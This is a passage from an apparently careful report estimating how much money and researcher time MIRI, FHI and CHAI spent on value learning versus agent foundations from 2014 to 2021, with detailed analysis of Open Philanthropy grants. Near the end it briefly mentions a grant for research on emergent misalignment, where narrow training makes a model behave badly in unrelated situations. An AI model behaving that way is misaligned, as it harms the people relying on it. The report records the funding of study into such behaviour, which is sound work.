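| Daniel Dewey | Until early 2015 (assumed) | 0–0.3 | 0–0.6 | 0–0.3 |
| Jan Leike | 2016, then associate | 0–0.2 | 0–0.4 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Ben Levinstein | 2015 to summer 2016 | 0 | 0 | 0.3–1.5 |
| Interns and assistants | Mainly 2016 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–1.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.4–4.3 | 3.4–8.0 | 0.4–2.7 |

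The narrow estimate assumes that Evans spent between half a year and a full year on value learning in 2015, depending partly on when he arrived. It assumes 30 to 70 per cent of his time in 2016, when he was writing the textbook and running an internship programme, and 10 to 30 per cent in 2017. For Armstrong, it assumes at most 20 per cent in 2014 and 2015, 10 to 30 per cent in 2016 and 20 to 50 per cent in 2017. The broad count assumes that Armstrong spent 40 to 80 per cent of his time on control and human values combined. These shares are judgements based on what each person published or was reported to be doing.

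FHI probably spent more time on value learning in the narrow sense than on agent foundations, although the ranges overlap. The high figure for agent foundations depends mostly on Levinstein, who alone supplied one and a half researcher-years if he arrived in January 2015 and all his work counts. For 2015 to 2017, the years for which MIRI's work can be divided, FHI's count for narrow value learning is 1.4 to 3.9 researcher-years, compared with about 1.7 at MIRI. So FHI may well have done more value-learning work than MIRI, although hardly any of FHI's staff worked on the subject.

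### What this research cost

FHI had around 24 people at the end of 2016, including support staff and research associates, some of whom had their main jobs elsewhere. Dividing £1 million a year by 24 gives about £42,000 each, or roughly $50,000. This is too low for a researcher, whose cost should include a share of the support staff. If 12 of the 24 were paid researchers, each cost about £83,000 a year, or $100,000. If only eight were, each cost about $150,000. FHI did not publish the number of paid researchers, so the main assumption here is $100,000 per researcher per year. The table gives the cost from 2014 to 2017 in millions of dollars.

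| Work | At $50,000 per researcher-year | At $100,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning, narrow | 0.07–0.22 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Value learning, broad | 0.17–0.40 | 0.34–0.80 | 0.51–1.20 |
| Agent foundations | 0.02–0.14 | 0.04–0.27 | 0.06–0.41 |

Under the main assumption, value learning in the narrow sense took between 4 and 11 per cent of FHI's budget in 2016 and 2017. A researcher-year cost well under half as much at FHI as at MIRI, so comparing the two institutes by money alone would understate FHI's contribution.

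### Where the records run out

There is much less evidence for 2018 to 2021. FHI reached its peak size in this period, and the Governance of AI Program became its largest team. FHI also offered full funding to up to eight graduate students and took on early-career researchers for two years at a time. Sandberg describes FHI's research by subject but gives no budget or staff count for any subject. His history includes a photograph of six people at an AI safety discussion in January 2018, but he does not say which of them FHI employed or what they were working on.

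A low estimate for these four years counts only a tenth of Armstrong's time, or 0.4 researcher-years in the narrow count. A high estimate is 7.5 researcher-years. Half of Armstrong's time and a quarter of Evans's account for three of these. The other 4.5 are an allowance for two graduate students working on value learning for three years each, at three-quarters of full time, as in the estimate for Berkeley's students. For agent foundations, the low estimate is zero and the high estimate is 4.9 researcher-years, which combines the same allowance for students with a tenth of Armstrong's time.

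From 2014 to 2021, value learning in the narrow sense therefore took between 1.8 and 11.8 researcher-years, or about $0.2 million to $1.2 million at $100,000 per researcher-year. The higher sum is less than 6 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI. Students account for more than a third of the higher estimate, so a list of their thesis topics would narrow the range more than FHI's accounts would.

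## Comparing what Open Philanthropy gave to each kind of research

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $14.6 million in general support between 2016 and 2020, and by January 2021 it had awarded CHAI $17.7 million. Those totals are fairly close, but at earlier dates one recipient's total was far larger than the other's. Comparing the two kinds of research is harder because outsiders don't know how much of MIRI's money paid for agent foundations after 2017. This comparison excludes FHI's $20.4 million because nearly all of it went to other subjects.

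### The 2016 review of MIRI

Before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about reflective reasoning (how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own), so none was about learning what people want.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) examined each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI presented the remaining result, Garrabrant's logical induction, in person and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it.

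The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in theorem-proving software, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They also agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

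There are reasons not to treat this as final. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and it was particularly tentative in its judgement of the agenda's relevance. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. That prediction makes the poor reviews weaker evidence against MIRI, but it also means good work and bad work would have been hard to tell apart.

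Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had doubts about agent foundations. It gave that much partly because MIRI might be right about its research, few other people were working full-time on risks from advanced AI, and the new machine-learning agenda might produce better results. Open Philanthropy also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having drawn attention early to the value alignment problem.

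The option Open Philanthropy rejected would have given MIRI more per year than the $1.11 million CHAI received annually from its founding grant. Open Philanthropy's low opinion of agent foundations therefore explains much of the gap between the two grants it made that August. Its reasons for funding CHAI were mostly about building an academic field, so the gap doesn't show that it preferred value learning.

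### Larger grants from 2017 to 2020

Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that it was unlikely to still be renewing its support for MIRI in two or three years unless the case for MIRI's research became stronger. It renewed the grant after 14 months, at two and a half times the previous annual amount.

Open Philanthropy increased its second grant to MIRI mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction, the one result that no outside academic had assessed in the first review. It did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the machine-learning community regarded as outstanding. In 2016 it had found nobody comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work.

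Overall, its technical advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But it had become more confident that MIRI's research had at least a small chance of being extremely valuable, a much weaker claim than that the research was probably useful. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because by then it had made several other grants in AI safety.

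The table shows all four general support grants. The lengths of the first and last are assumptions. Open Philanthropy expected to consider renewing the first after a year, and MIRI treated the last as support for its plans in 2020 and 2021.

| Date | Amount | Term | Amount per year | How Open Philanthropy chose the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year (assumed) | $500,000 | Staff judgement after the technical review |
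| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Aim of funding about half of MIRI's budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years (assumed) | $3,851,875 | Committee |

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, and the 2017 grant covered a third of that. The grant would have covered 45 per cent, close to the intended half, if MIRI had spent the $2.8 million it expected to.

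The 2019 grant supplemented the 2017 one, which still had more than a year and a half to run. Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount by combining its members' judgements, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The amount in the table includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019. MIRI planned to use the grant for research, a summer fellowship, internships and workshops for computer scientists.

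The same committee chose the amount for 2020. In both years, Open Philanthropy said its view of the basic arguments for and against supporting MIRI had changed little. The large increase in 2020 is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to think more highly of agent foundations. The committee may have had other reasons, such as MIRI's plans to grow, but the grant announcements don't break down its members' views.

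### Why the 2020 grant has two amounts

Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the award at $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure. Open Philanthropy had expected the difference to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, through a new funding partnership. When MIRI (2020) announced the grant, it thanked Delo and his philanthropic adviser as well as Open Philanthropy.

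Delo never paid his share. After he faced legal charges, Open Philanthropy ended the partnership, and its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, covered his part of the grants already promised. The full $7,703,750 therefore counts toward Open Philanthropy's total for MIRI. Leaving out Delo's share would reduce that total from $14.6 million to $13.1 million.

The total leaves out two smaller awards, neither of which was general support for MIRI's own research. One was $150,000 for an AI safety retraining project at MIRI. The other was $50,000 that passed through MIRI to the forecasting project AI Impacts, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)*.

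### How the comparison changes with the date

The next table totals the general support Open Philanthropy had committed to MIRI, and its direct grants to Berkeley for CHAI, by each of five dates. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Up to and including | MIRI | CHAI | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 0.50 | 5.56 | CHAI, 11 to 1 |
| October 2017 | 4.25 | 5.56 | CHAI, 1.3 to 1 |
| November 2019 | 6.90 | 5.76 | MIRI, 1.2 to 1 |
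| December 2020 | 14.61 | 5.76 | MIRI, 2.5 to 1 |
| January 2021 | 14.61 | 17.71 | CHAI, 1.2 to 1 |

Open Philanthropy's grants in August 2016 could suggest that it favored value learning over agent foundations, but its grants through December 2020 could suggest the opposite. CHAI's renewal in January 2021 put value learning ahead again.

Much of this change comes from the length of the grants. CHAI's founding grant had to last five years, so CHAI needed little new money before 2021, while MIRI received three new grants in that time. CHAI's 2016 grant was 11 times the size of MIRI's in total, but only 2.2 times the size per year.

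If we count the $955,000 that Open Philanthropy gave to BERI for engineers and other support at CHAI, MIRI's lead at the end of 2020 falls to 2.2 to 1, and CHAI's lead in January 2021 rises to 1.3 to 1. The January figure also includes an increase to the renewal, which Open Philanthropy seems to have added later. Without that increase, CHAI would still have been ahead, by slightly less than 1.2 to 1.

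### The same grants by year

Spreading each grant over the years it covers gives a steadier comparison. In 2019, for example, MIRI had $2.47 million, with $1.25 million from a full year of its 2017 grant and $1.22 million from 11 months of its February 2019 grant. This was 1.7 times CHAI's $1.44 million.

Two other calculations for 2019 give different ratios. Open Philanthropy's new commitments to MIRI that year were 2.3 times those to CHAI if the BERI grants are included. Its total commitments to MIRI by then were only 1.2 times what it had given directly to CHAI. The annualised ratio is the best guide to that year's work.

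The table gives the annualised amounts in millions of dollars. The CHAI column includes the grants made through BERI.

| Year | MIRI | CHAI | MIRI as a multiple of CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from September) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 2017 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.6 |
| 2018 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 2.47 | 1.44 | 1.7 |
| 2020 | 5.79 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| 2021 | 3.96 | 3.51 | 1.1 |
| Total | 14.29 | 9.10 | 1.6 |

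By this measure, MIRI was ahead every year from 2018 to 2021. CHAI's lead in commitments after January 2021 comes from money intended mostly for later years. If the renewal started on the later date, CHAI's figure for 2021 would be about half of MIRI's.

The 2020 figure for MIRI is very high because three grants overlapped for most of that year. MIRI probably didn't spend all $5.79 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, since its spending from all sources was just over $3.75 million in 2018 and $6.51 million in 2024. Some of the money probably went into reserves. Counting that part in a later year would lower the 2020 figure but would not change the $14.6 million total.

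### How much of MIRI's support paid for agent foundations?

Not all of the $14.6 million went to agent foundations, because general support also paid for administration, recruitment and whatever research MIRI chose to do. Value learning in the narrow sense took about 15 per cent of MIRI's spending in 2016 and 9 per cent in 2017. Applying those shares to Open Philanthropy's annualised support gives about $80,000 for the two years.

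The larger problem is that about 94 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, or $13.8 million, was for 2018 or later, when much of MIRI's research was private. If half of that money went to the software-heavy programme that MIRI began in 2017, at most about $7 million was left for agent foundations.

We can calculate how large the agent-foundations share would have to be for its funding to equal the value-learning funding at CHAI, without guessing the actual share. The CHAI estimates include the BERI grants and use the main shares from its papers, 39 per cent for the narrow count and 59 per cent for the broad count.

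| Grants compared | Share needed to match the narrow count | Share needed to match the broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments up to December 2020 | 18% | 27% |
| Commitments up to January 2021 | 49% | 75% |
| Annualised amounts, 2016 to 2021 | 25% | 38% |

For example, in the narrow count, Open Philanthropy committed $7.2 million to CHAI up to January 2021. If MIRI spent less than 49 per cent of its $14.6 million on agent foundations, that research received less than CHAI did.

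MIRI very probably exceeded the 18 per cent in the first row. Most of its new researchers in 2017 had a background in agent foundations, and it kept an agent foundations team until 2024. It is much less clear that MIRI exceeded 49 per cent, because it also hired many engineers. But the 49 per cent threshold is probably too high, because value learning became a smaller part of CHAI's research after 2021. Applying the 21 per cent share from CHAI's 2022–23 papers to the renewal lowers the threshold to about 35 per cent.

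Open Philanthropy therefore probably paid for more agent-foundations research than narrow value learning through these two institutions between 2016 and 2021. This conclusion is less certain for the broad count, and it depends on how MIRI divided its research time, which MIRI never published.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 programme

Open Philanthropy was already paying for both kinds of research before its first grants to MIRI and CHAI. In 2015 it added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Elon Musk had started with $6 million for the first round. The institute had to spend Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not easily fund one-year and two-year projects without leaving some of the later money unused. Open Philanthropy's contribution relaxed that limit and let the institute fund more proposals.

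Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) listed value learning among the research directions it called particularly promising, "though with low confidence". It said early attempts to have AI systems learn human values might inform later work on more advanced systems, and gave the projects led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano as examples. The list also included transparency, robustness to unfamiliar situations, and calibration, which is an AI system's ability to judge how sure it should be. It did not include decision theory or logical uncertainty.

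The 37 awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's annual report add up to $6,704,830, although the report gives a total of $7.1 million. The institute's later summary of the programme gives $6.5 million. The table below uses the sum of the individual awards.

| Kind of work | Awards | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning, narrow count | 3 | $589,939 | 9% |
| Other work in the broad count | 5 | $775,000 | 12% |
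| Agent foundations | 2 | $286,750 | 4% |
| Strategic research centre at Oxford | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Other projects | 22 | $3,104,334 | 46% |

The narrow count consists of the projects by Russell, Evans and Kaj Sotala. Open Philanthropy's three examples include Christiano instead of Sotala and add up to $619,939, so the choice between the lists hardly changes the total. Sotala planned to find out whether AI systems could acquire concepts the way people do. The Future of Life Institute's *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* explains that a system would need concepts similar to ours to understand our values. The other five projects in the broad count are Christiano's work on human oversight and four on ethics or on systems that police other systems.

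MIRI's $250,000 project is hard to classify. MIRI's announcement made it sound like value learning, describing it as research on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, but the abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* lists four rather different problems. The first is corrigibility, and the next two, agents that are part of their environment and cooperation between agents, belong to agent foundations. The last is ontology identification, which concerns goals written in terms that may not match the system's own model of the world.

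The table counts the project as agent foundations because two of the four problems belong there and several of the resulting papers were about logical uncertainty. Putting the whole award in the broad count instead would leave only $36,750 for agent foundations, from Ramana Kumar's grant at Cambridge to build a toy model of agents that reason about modifying themselves. Such an agent has to trust its successor, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a proof system strong enough for the task can't generally prove its own consistency. Kumar wanted to implement partial solutions that other researchers had worked out only on paper.

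Two projects under "Other" could also be counted as agent foundations. Bas Steunebrink's $196,650 project on self-modifying systems addressed the same problem as Kumar's, but with experiments instead of proofs. Stefano Ermon's $250,000 project at Stanford aimed to develop fast methods of calculating probabilities with guarantees of accuracy. This resembles work on logical uncertainty because it deals with calculations too difficult to do exactly. But Ermon was interested in uncertainty about the world, such as whether a pedestrian will cross the road, not in the probability of unproved mathematical claims.

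Adding Steunebrink's project would raise the agent foundations total to $483,400, still below narrow value learning. Adding Ermon's as well would raise it to $733,400, which is above the narrow value learning total but well below the broad one. By the definitions used here, which count neither project as agent foundations, narrow value learning received about twice as much as agent foundations, and broad value learning nearly five times as much. These ratios describe a competition for outside proposals, many from universities. They don't measure the whole field in 2015, because MIRI already had its own budget for agent foundations.

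### How much of that programme was Open Philanthropy's?

There are two ways to divide Open Philanthropy's contribution among projects. The simpler is to assume that it funded the same share of every award, about 18 per cent. This gives $104,000 for value learning in the narrow sense, $241,000 for value learning in the broad sense and $51,000 for agent foundations.

The other method asks which projects would not have received money without Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy did not name them, and thought the institute might have funded some anyway by making other awards smaller. Its effect on funding for narrow value learning could therefore have been anywhere from zero to the full $590,000.

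Besides giving money, Open Philanthropy had influence through Dario Amodei, its adviser on the selection panel, who argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those eventually received grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him. It did not say whether any of the four were about value learning.

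The same review gives two reasons to be careful when estimating research effort from these grants. Open Philanthropy had become more concerned that some academics might apply the label "AI safety research" to work they would have done anyway. If they did, the awards overstate the amount of new research on value learning. But many three-year projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Universities or other funders may have paid for some of the researchers' time, so the awards may also understate the effort.

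Even the maximum of $590,000 would add only about 8 per cent to the $7.2 million estimated for narrow value learning in the CHAI commitments. The programme is evidence of Open Philanthropy's early interest, but it was not a large part of its spending.

### Other academic grants

The grants below are only some of the ones Open Philanthropy later made for academic work related to value learning, so their sum is a minimum.

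| Recipient | Amount | Work | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven academics working on human feedback | About $4.8 million (estimated) | Better ways to use human feedback | Broad count only |
| Daniel Brown, University of Utah | $140,000 | Checking whether AI systems share human values | Broad count only |
| Brian Christian, University of Oxford | $37,903 | Doctoral research on human preferences | Both counts |

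The first row is part of a $15,700,072 programme for alignment projects that used deep learning. Open Philanthropy grouped the 23 recipients by research direction but did not publish individual amounts. Seven were working on techniques for improving human feedback. Together, those seven received about $4.8 million if every recipient got the same amount, or about $2.4 million if their average grant was half the programme's average.

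None of the programme's named directions was value learning in the narrow sense or agent foundations. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the original CIRL paper, was among the recipients, but under "Truthful and honest AI", so a grant to an IRL researcher doesn't necessarily belong in the narrow count. Agent foundations was absent because Open Philanthropy had asked specifically for projects that worked with deep learning systems, which most research on decision theory and logical uncertainty doesn't do. Its absence is therefore weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy ranked the two fields.

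Brown's project at Utah is a borderline case. Checking a system's values requires some evidence of what people want, but Open Philanthropy describes the project's purpose as verification. The grant is too small for its classification to matter. Christian's award fits the narrow count more clearly. Open Philanthropy supported his psychology doctorate because a better understanding of human preferences could inform AI alignment work.

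If the estimate for human feedback is roughly right, these later academic grants added almost as much to the broad count as CHAI's founding grant did. They added less than $40,000 to the narrow count. Open Philanthropy's academic funding had come to cover much more than learning preferences from behaviour, the programme CHAI represented in 2016.

### Who has paid for each field recently?

Current funding for value learning is difficult to separate from funding for other work on people and machines. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $775,000 for the InterACT Lab at Berkeley, which Anca Dragan founded, and another $59,400 for the lab through BERI. Dragan co-wrote the CIRL paper, but her group also studies how robots and people interact more generally. Without a list of the projects these grants paid for, none of the $834,400 can be confidently included in the narrow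 count.

The same list includes $1,557,000 for operating expenses at Timaeus, which studies how the structure of neural networks develops during training. Some of that work is very mathematical, but it isn't about how an ideal agent should reason, so it doesn't count as agent foundations here. The list also includes a 2025 general support grant of $4,132,488 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to Epoch AI, whose research on trends in AI belongs in neither field.

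Private donors have been at least as important to MIRI as Open Philanthropy. In 2021 MIRI received two cryptocurrency gifts totaling almost $20 million, more than all of Open Philanthropy's general support over the previous five years. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports $15,592,829 from an anonymous donor and $4,378,159 from Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

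The anonymous donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5.6 million became available in 2025. MIRI had changed its strategy by then, so a gift that might have looked like support for agent foundations in 2021 could pay for quite different work.

Some funders still support decision theory on a very small scale. In March 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk paid Tim Parker £1,200 for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents, in which agents coordinate by reasoning about each other's decisions, without communicating or otherwise affecting each other. The topic is closely related to the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs in MIRI's 2014 agenda. The centre's other recent grants included $5,000 in February 2026 for modelling the conditions that could lead to particular harmful scenarios, and $1,300 in October 2025 for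 research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

These examples are too few to show which field receives more money in 2025 and 2026. But they show that comparing MIRI with CHAI is no longer a good way to compare the fields, because MIRI has no agent-foundations team and much of the recent money related to human preferences goes to other laboratories.

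## Adding up the totals and checking them

From 2014 to 2021, MIRI, FHI and CHAI together spent about $14.4 million on agent foundations and $6.2 million on value learning in the narrow sense. Each area received about 40 researcher-years, but value learning cost less because doctoral students did much of the work, and they cost far less than MIRI's staff. Both comparisons depend on how MIRI divided its largely private research between the two areas after 2017.

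### Avoiding double counting

These totals count money when an institute spent it and leave out the grants that funded the spending. MIRI and CHAI spent about $41 million over the period. Including Open Philanthropy's annualised grants to them, about $23 million, would inflate that figure by more than half.

Some money passed through several organisations before being spent. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists grants to MIRI of $600,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Open Philanthropy also funded. MIRI's spending already includes any of this money it used. Timelines also lists Open Philanthropy's February 2019 grant to MIRI as $2,112,500, which is $540,000 less than Open Philanthropy's own figure, probably because it omits the money Open Philanthropy added that November. This discrepancy doesn't affect totals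 based on spending.

The Future of Life Institute's grants could also be counted twice, since about $1.2 million of that money came from Open Philanthropy. Malo Bourgon's review of 2015 lists three of these grants that MIRI administered: $250,000 for its own agenda, $49,310 for AI Impacts and $36,750 for Ramana Kumar's project. Anyone adding up awards by university could count Kumar's grant once at Cambridge and again in MIRI's budget. The estimate of Owain Evans's time at FHI already covers his grant. Stuart Russell's $342,727 grant is the only large value-learning award that may be missing from the totals, because his project began before CHAI did. Including all of it would raise the narrow total by about 6 per cent.

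MIRI also paid Stuart Armstrong as an associate, but his hours are counted only at FHI because MIRI's researcher-years cover only its core team. His pay is harder to separate and may be partly counted twice, since MIRI's budget includes what it paid him and the FHI estimate includes the cost of all his relevant hours. If MIRI paid for a quarter of his time for six years, the overlap would be about $150,000, or 1.4 per cent of the broad total.

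MIRI and Russell's group also had a joint grant for work on corrigibility. Neither MIRI's strategy update nor Bourgon's review gives the amount. The work belongs only in the broad count, and the grant has no separate row because each group's spending should already include its share of the grant.

### Filling the gaps

The earlier estimates don't cover every institute for all eight years. The best evidence for MIRI's 2014 spending is that its contributions grew by 28 per cent to $1.58 million in 2015, so it raised about $1.24 million the year before. The totals assume that in 2014 it spent $1.1 million and had 2.5 researcher-years from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whose hiring MIRI announced in March 2014. One of the six reports supporting the 2014 agenda was about value learning and another was about corrigibility, so a sensible upper limit is one-sixth for the narrow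 share and one-third for the broad share. The main estimates are 10 and 20 per cent.

MIRI's budget for 2018 to 2021 is easier to estimate than its research. It spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and $6.0 million in 2019, and planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020. The totals use the planned amount for 2020 and, as an assumption, the same amount for 2021. MIRI had at least eight researchers at the end of 2017 and said two years later that its research team had doubled. If the team grew evenly to 16 and then stayed that size, it supplied 56 researcher-years from 2018 to 2021.

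We assume that agent foundations took 40 per cent of this money and time, with a range of 20 to 60 per cent. The main figure comes from a rough count of staff. We count five people under agent foundations: Scott Garrabrant and the four researchers who replaced the machine-learning team in 2017. At least seven others, mostly programmers, had joined by early 2020. Five out of 12 is 42 per cent, but some of the five may also have worked on the private programme. We assume that value learning took up to 5 per cent in the narrow count and up to 10 per cent in the broad count, and we use the midpoints as the main estimates.

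The earlier estimate of CHAI's spending, $13.6 million, needs correcting because it relied on a late-2018 forecast that the centre would spend about $3 million in 2019. According to later figures, the centre spent $1.45 million in 2018 and $2.0 million in 2019, and planned to spend $2.15 million in 2020. These figures are more believable because they reduce the unexplained part of CHAI's 2019 budget from about $1.4 million to $0.4 million. They also suggest that CHAI spent less than Open Philanthropy's two-year forecast. With these figures, CHAI's total for 2016 to 2021 falls to $11.0 million. Its researcher-years stay the same because they come from headcounts. One of its 88 technical publications for 2017 and 2019 was clearly about agent foundations, so that work is assumed to take 1 per cent of its effort, and at most 2 per cent.

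The broad count for FHI from 2018 to 2021 is between 1.6 and 14.2 researcher-years. The low estimate is 40 per cent of Armstrong's time. The high estimate combines 80 per cent of his time, half of Evans's and twice the earlier allowance for students. Armstrong was still working on value learning in this period. In 2019 he published a research agenda on turning a person's preferences into a utility function, and in 2020 he co-wrote *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. The main estimates for FHI are the midpoints of its ranges, at $100,000 per researcher-year.

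### The combined tables

This table gives spending from 2014 to 2021 in millions of dollars. Main estimates come first, with low and high values in brackets. Totals were calculated before rounding.

| Institute | Value learning, narrow | Value learning, broad | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 1.2 (0.2–2.5) | 2.8 (0.9–4.8) | 13.9 (8.4–19.7) |
| FHI | 0.7 (0.2–1.2) | 1.4 (0.5–2.2) | 0.4 (0.0–0.8) |
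| CHAI | 4.3 (2.0–7.1) | 6.5 (3.6–8.8) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Total | 6.2 (2.4–10.8) | 10.6 (5.1–15.8) | 14.4 (8.4–20.7) |

The next table gives researcher-years for the same period.

| Institute | Value learning, narrow | Value learning, broad | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3 (1–7) | 8 (3–13) | 36 (22–50) |
| FHI | 7 (2–12) | 14 (5–22) | 4 (0–8) |
| CHAI | 31 (14–51) | 47 (26–63) | 1 (0–2) |
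| Total | 41 (17–70) | 68 (34–98) | 40 (22–59) |

The totals in brackets are extreme cases, because they assume that every estimate is wrong in the same direction.

Agent foundations received 2.3 times as much money as value learning in the narrow sense and 1.4 times as much as value learning in the broad sense. It received as much researcher time as value learning in the narrow sense, but much less than value learning in the broad sense.

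The balance between agent foundations and narrow value learning changed a lot over the eight years, which can't be seen from the totals. From 2014 to 2017, agent foundations received about three times as much money as narrow value learning ($4.8 million to $1.6 million) and about twice as much researcher time (15 researcher-years to seven). From 2018 to 2021, narrow value learning received more researcher time, about 34 researcher-years to 26, and CHAI supplied 29 of the 34. The evidence about MIRI is much better for the earlier period, so agent foundations' early lead is more certain than the later shift towards value learning.

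### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others at their main values. The ratios divide the agent foundations figure by the value learning figure, so a ratio below 1 means value learning received more.

| Assumption | Ratio by money | Ratio by researcher time |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, narrow count | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Broad count instead of narrow | 1.4 | 0.6 |
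| A quarter of MIRI's machine-learning agenda was value learning, not half | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| All of that agenda was value learning | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 18 per cent of CHAI's work was value learning, not 39 per cent | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 65 per cent of CHAI's work was value learning | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Each doctoral student counts as a full researcher, not three-quarters | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Each doctoral student counts as half a researcher | 2.3 | 1.2 |
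| 20 per cent of MIRI's work after 2017 was agent foundations, not 40 per cent | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 60 per cent of MIRI's work after 2017 was agent foundations | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Both ratios vary most when CHAI's value-learning share is changed, and they fall furthest under the broad count. None of these changes alters which kind of research received more money. The main estimate for researcher time is nearly even, so several of the changes put one kind of research clearly ahead.

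The content of MIRI's machine-learning agenda was the least certain part of the 2016 estimate for MIRI, but it hardly matters here because the short-lived agenda cost only about $0.7 million in total. MIRI's research after 2017 matters more because its budget had grown so much. Narrow value learning would have received more money than agent foundations only if agent foundations had taken less than about 5 per cent of MIRI's spending from 2018 to 2021. That is very unlikely because MIRI kept a team working on agent foundations. For the broad count of value learning, the threshold is about 24 per cent, and a share below that is possible. Agent foundations' lead over narrow value learning is therefore much more certain than its lead over the broad count.

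Counting student time in full adds about nine researcher-years to narrow value learning, mostly at CHAI. Counting it for less would lower that total, but CHAI's figures also leave out its professors, while MIRI's include its senior researchers. Adding even a small part of the professors' time would offset some of the reduction.

### A check from MIRI's workshops

MIRI's workshops give some independent evidence of how it divided its effort before 2018. Timelines lists 19 workshops from 2014 to April 2017. Judging by their titles, 12 were about agent foundations, including all six in 2015. Four were about machine learning and AI safety, and one each was about preference specification, robustness and error tolerance, and transparency.

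Agent foundations accounts for 63 per cent of the workshops, compared with 70 per cent of MIRI's estimated spending for 2014 to 2017. The workshops on preferences, error tolerance and machine learning make up 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of spending in the broad count. Only the preference workshop clearly belongs in the narrow count, which is therefore 5 per cent of workshops and 10 per cent of spending. The workshop and spending shares are close, but most of the workshops lasted only two or three days and some were introductions for newcomers. The workshops are better evidence of what MIRI wanted to discuss with other people than of what its staff did for the rest of the year.

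### What the bibliographies can check

Riedel and Deibel compiled a bibliography of about 360 items on making transformative AI safe, meaning AI that would change society very deeply. They collected papers from existing reviews and asked organisations for lists of their work. They tried to cover all traditionally formatted research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations that focus at least partly on safety. When several organisations contributed to a paper, they split the credit equally. This prevents double counting but gives an organisation that helped slightly as much credit as the one that did most of the work.

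The bibliography sorts papers into technical research and "meta" subjects such as forecasting and governance. Alignment, corrigibility, decision theory and logical uncertainty are all classed as technical research, so the published totals can't be used to check the ratios above.

Riedel and Deibel do disagree with the tables about MIRI's importance. They name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety research, although MIRI spent nearly three times as much as CHAI. MIRI's policy of keeping research private is a likely reason. Apart from blog posts, the only MIRI work they list for 2020 is papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. One was Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which was available by 2017. Counting papers by publication date would therefore understate MIRI's private research and assign some of its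 public research to the wrong year.

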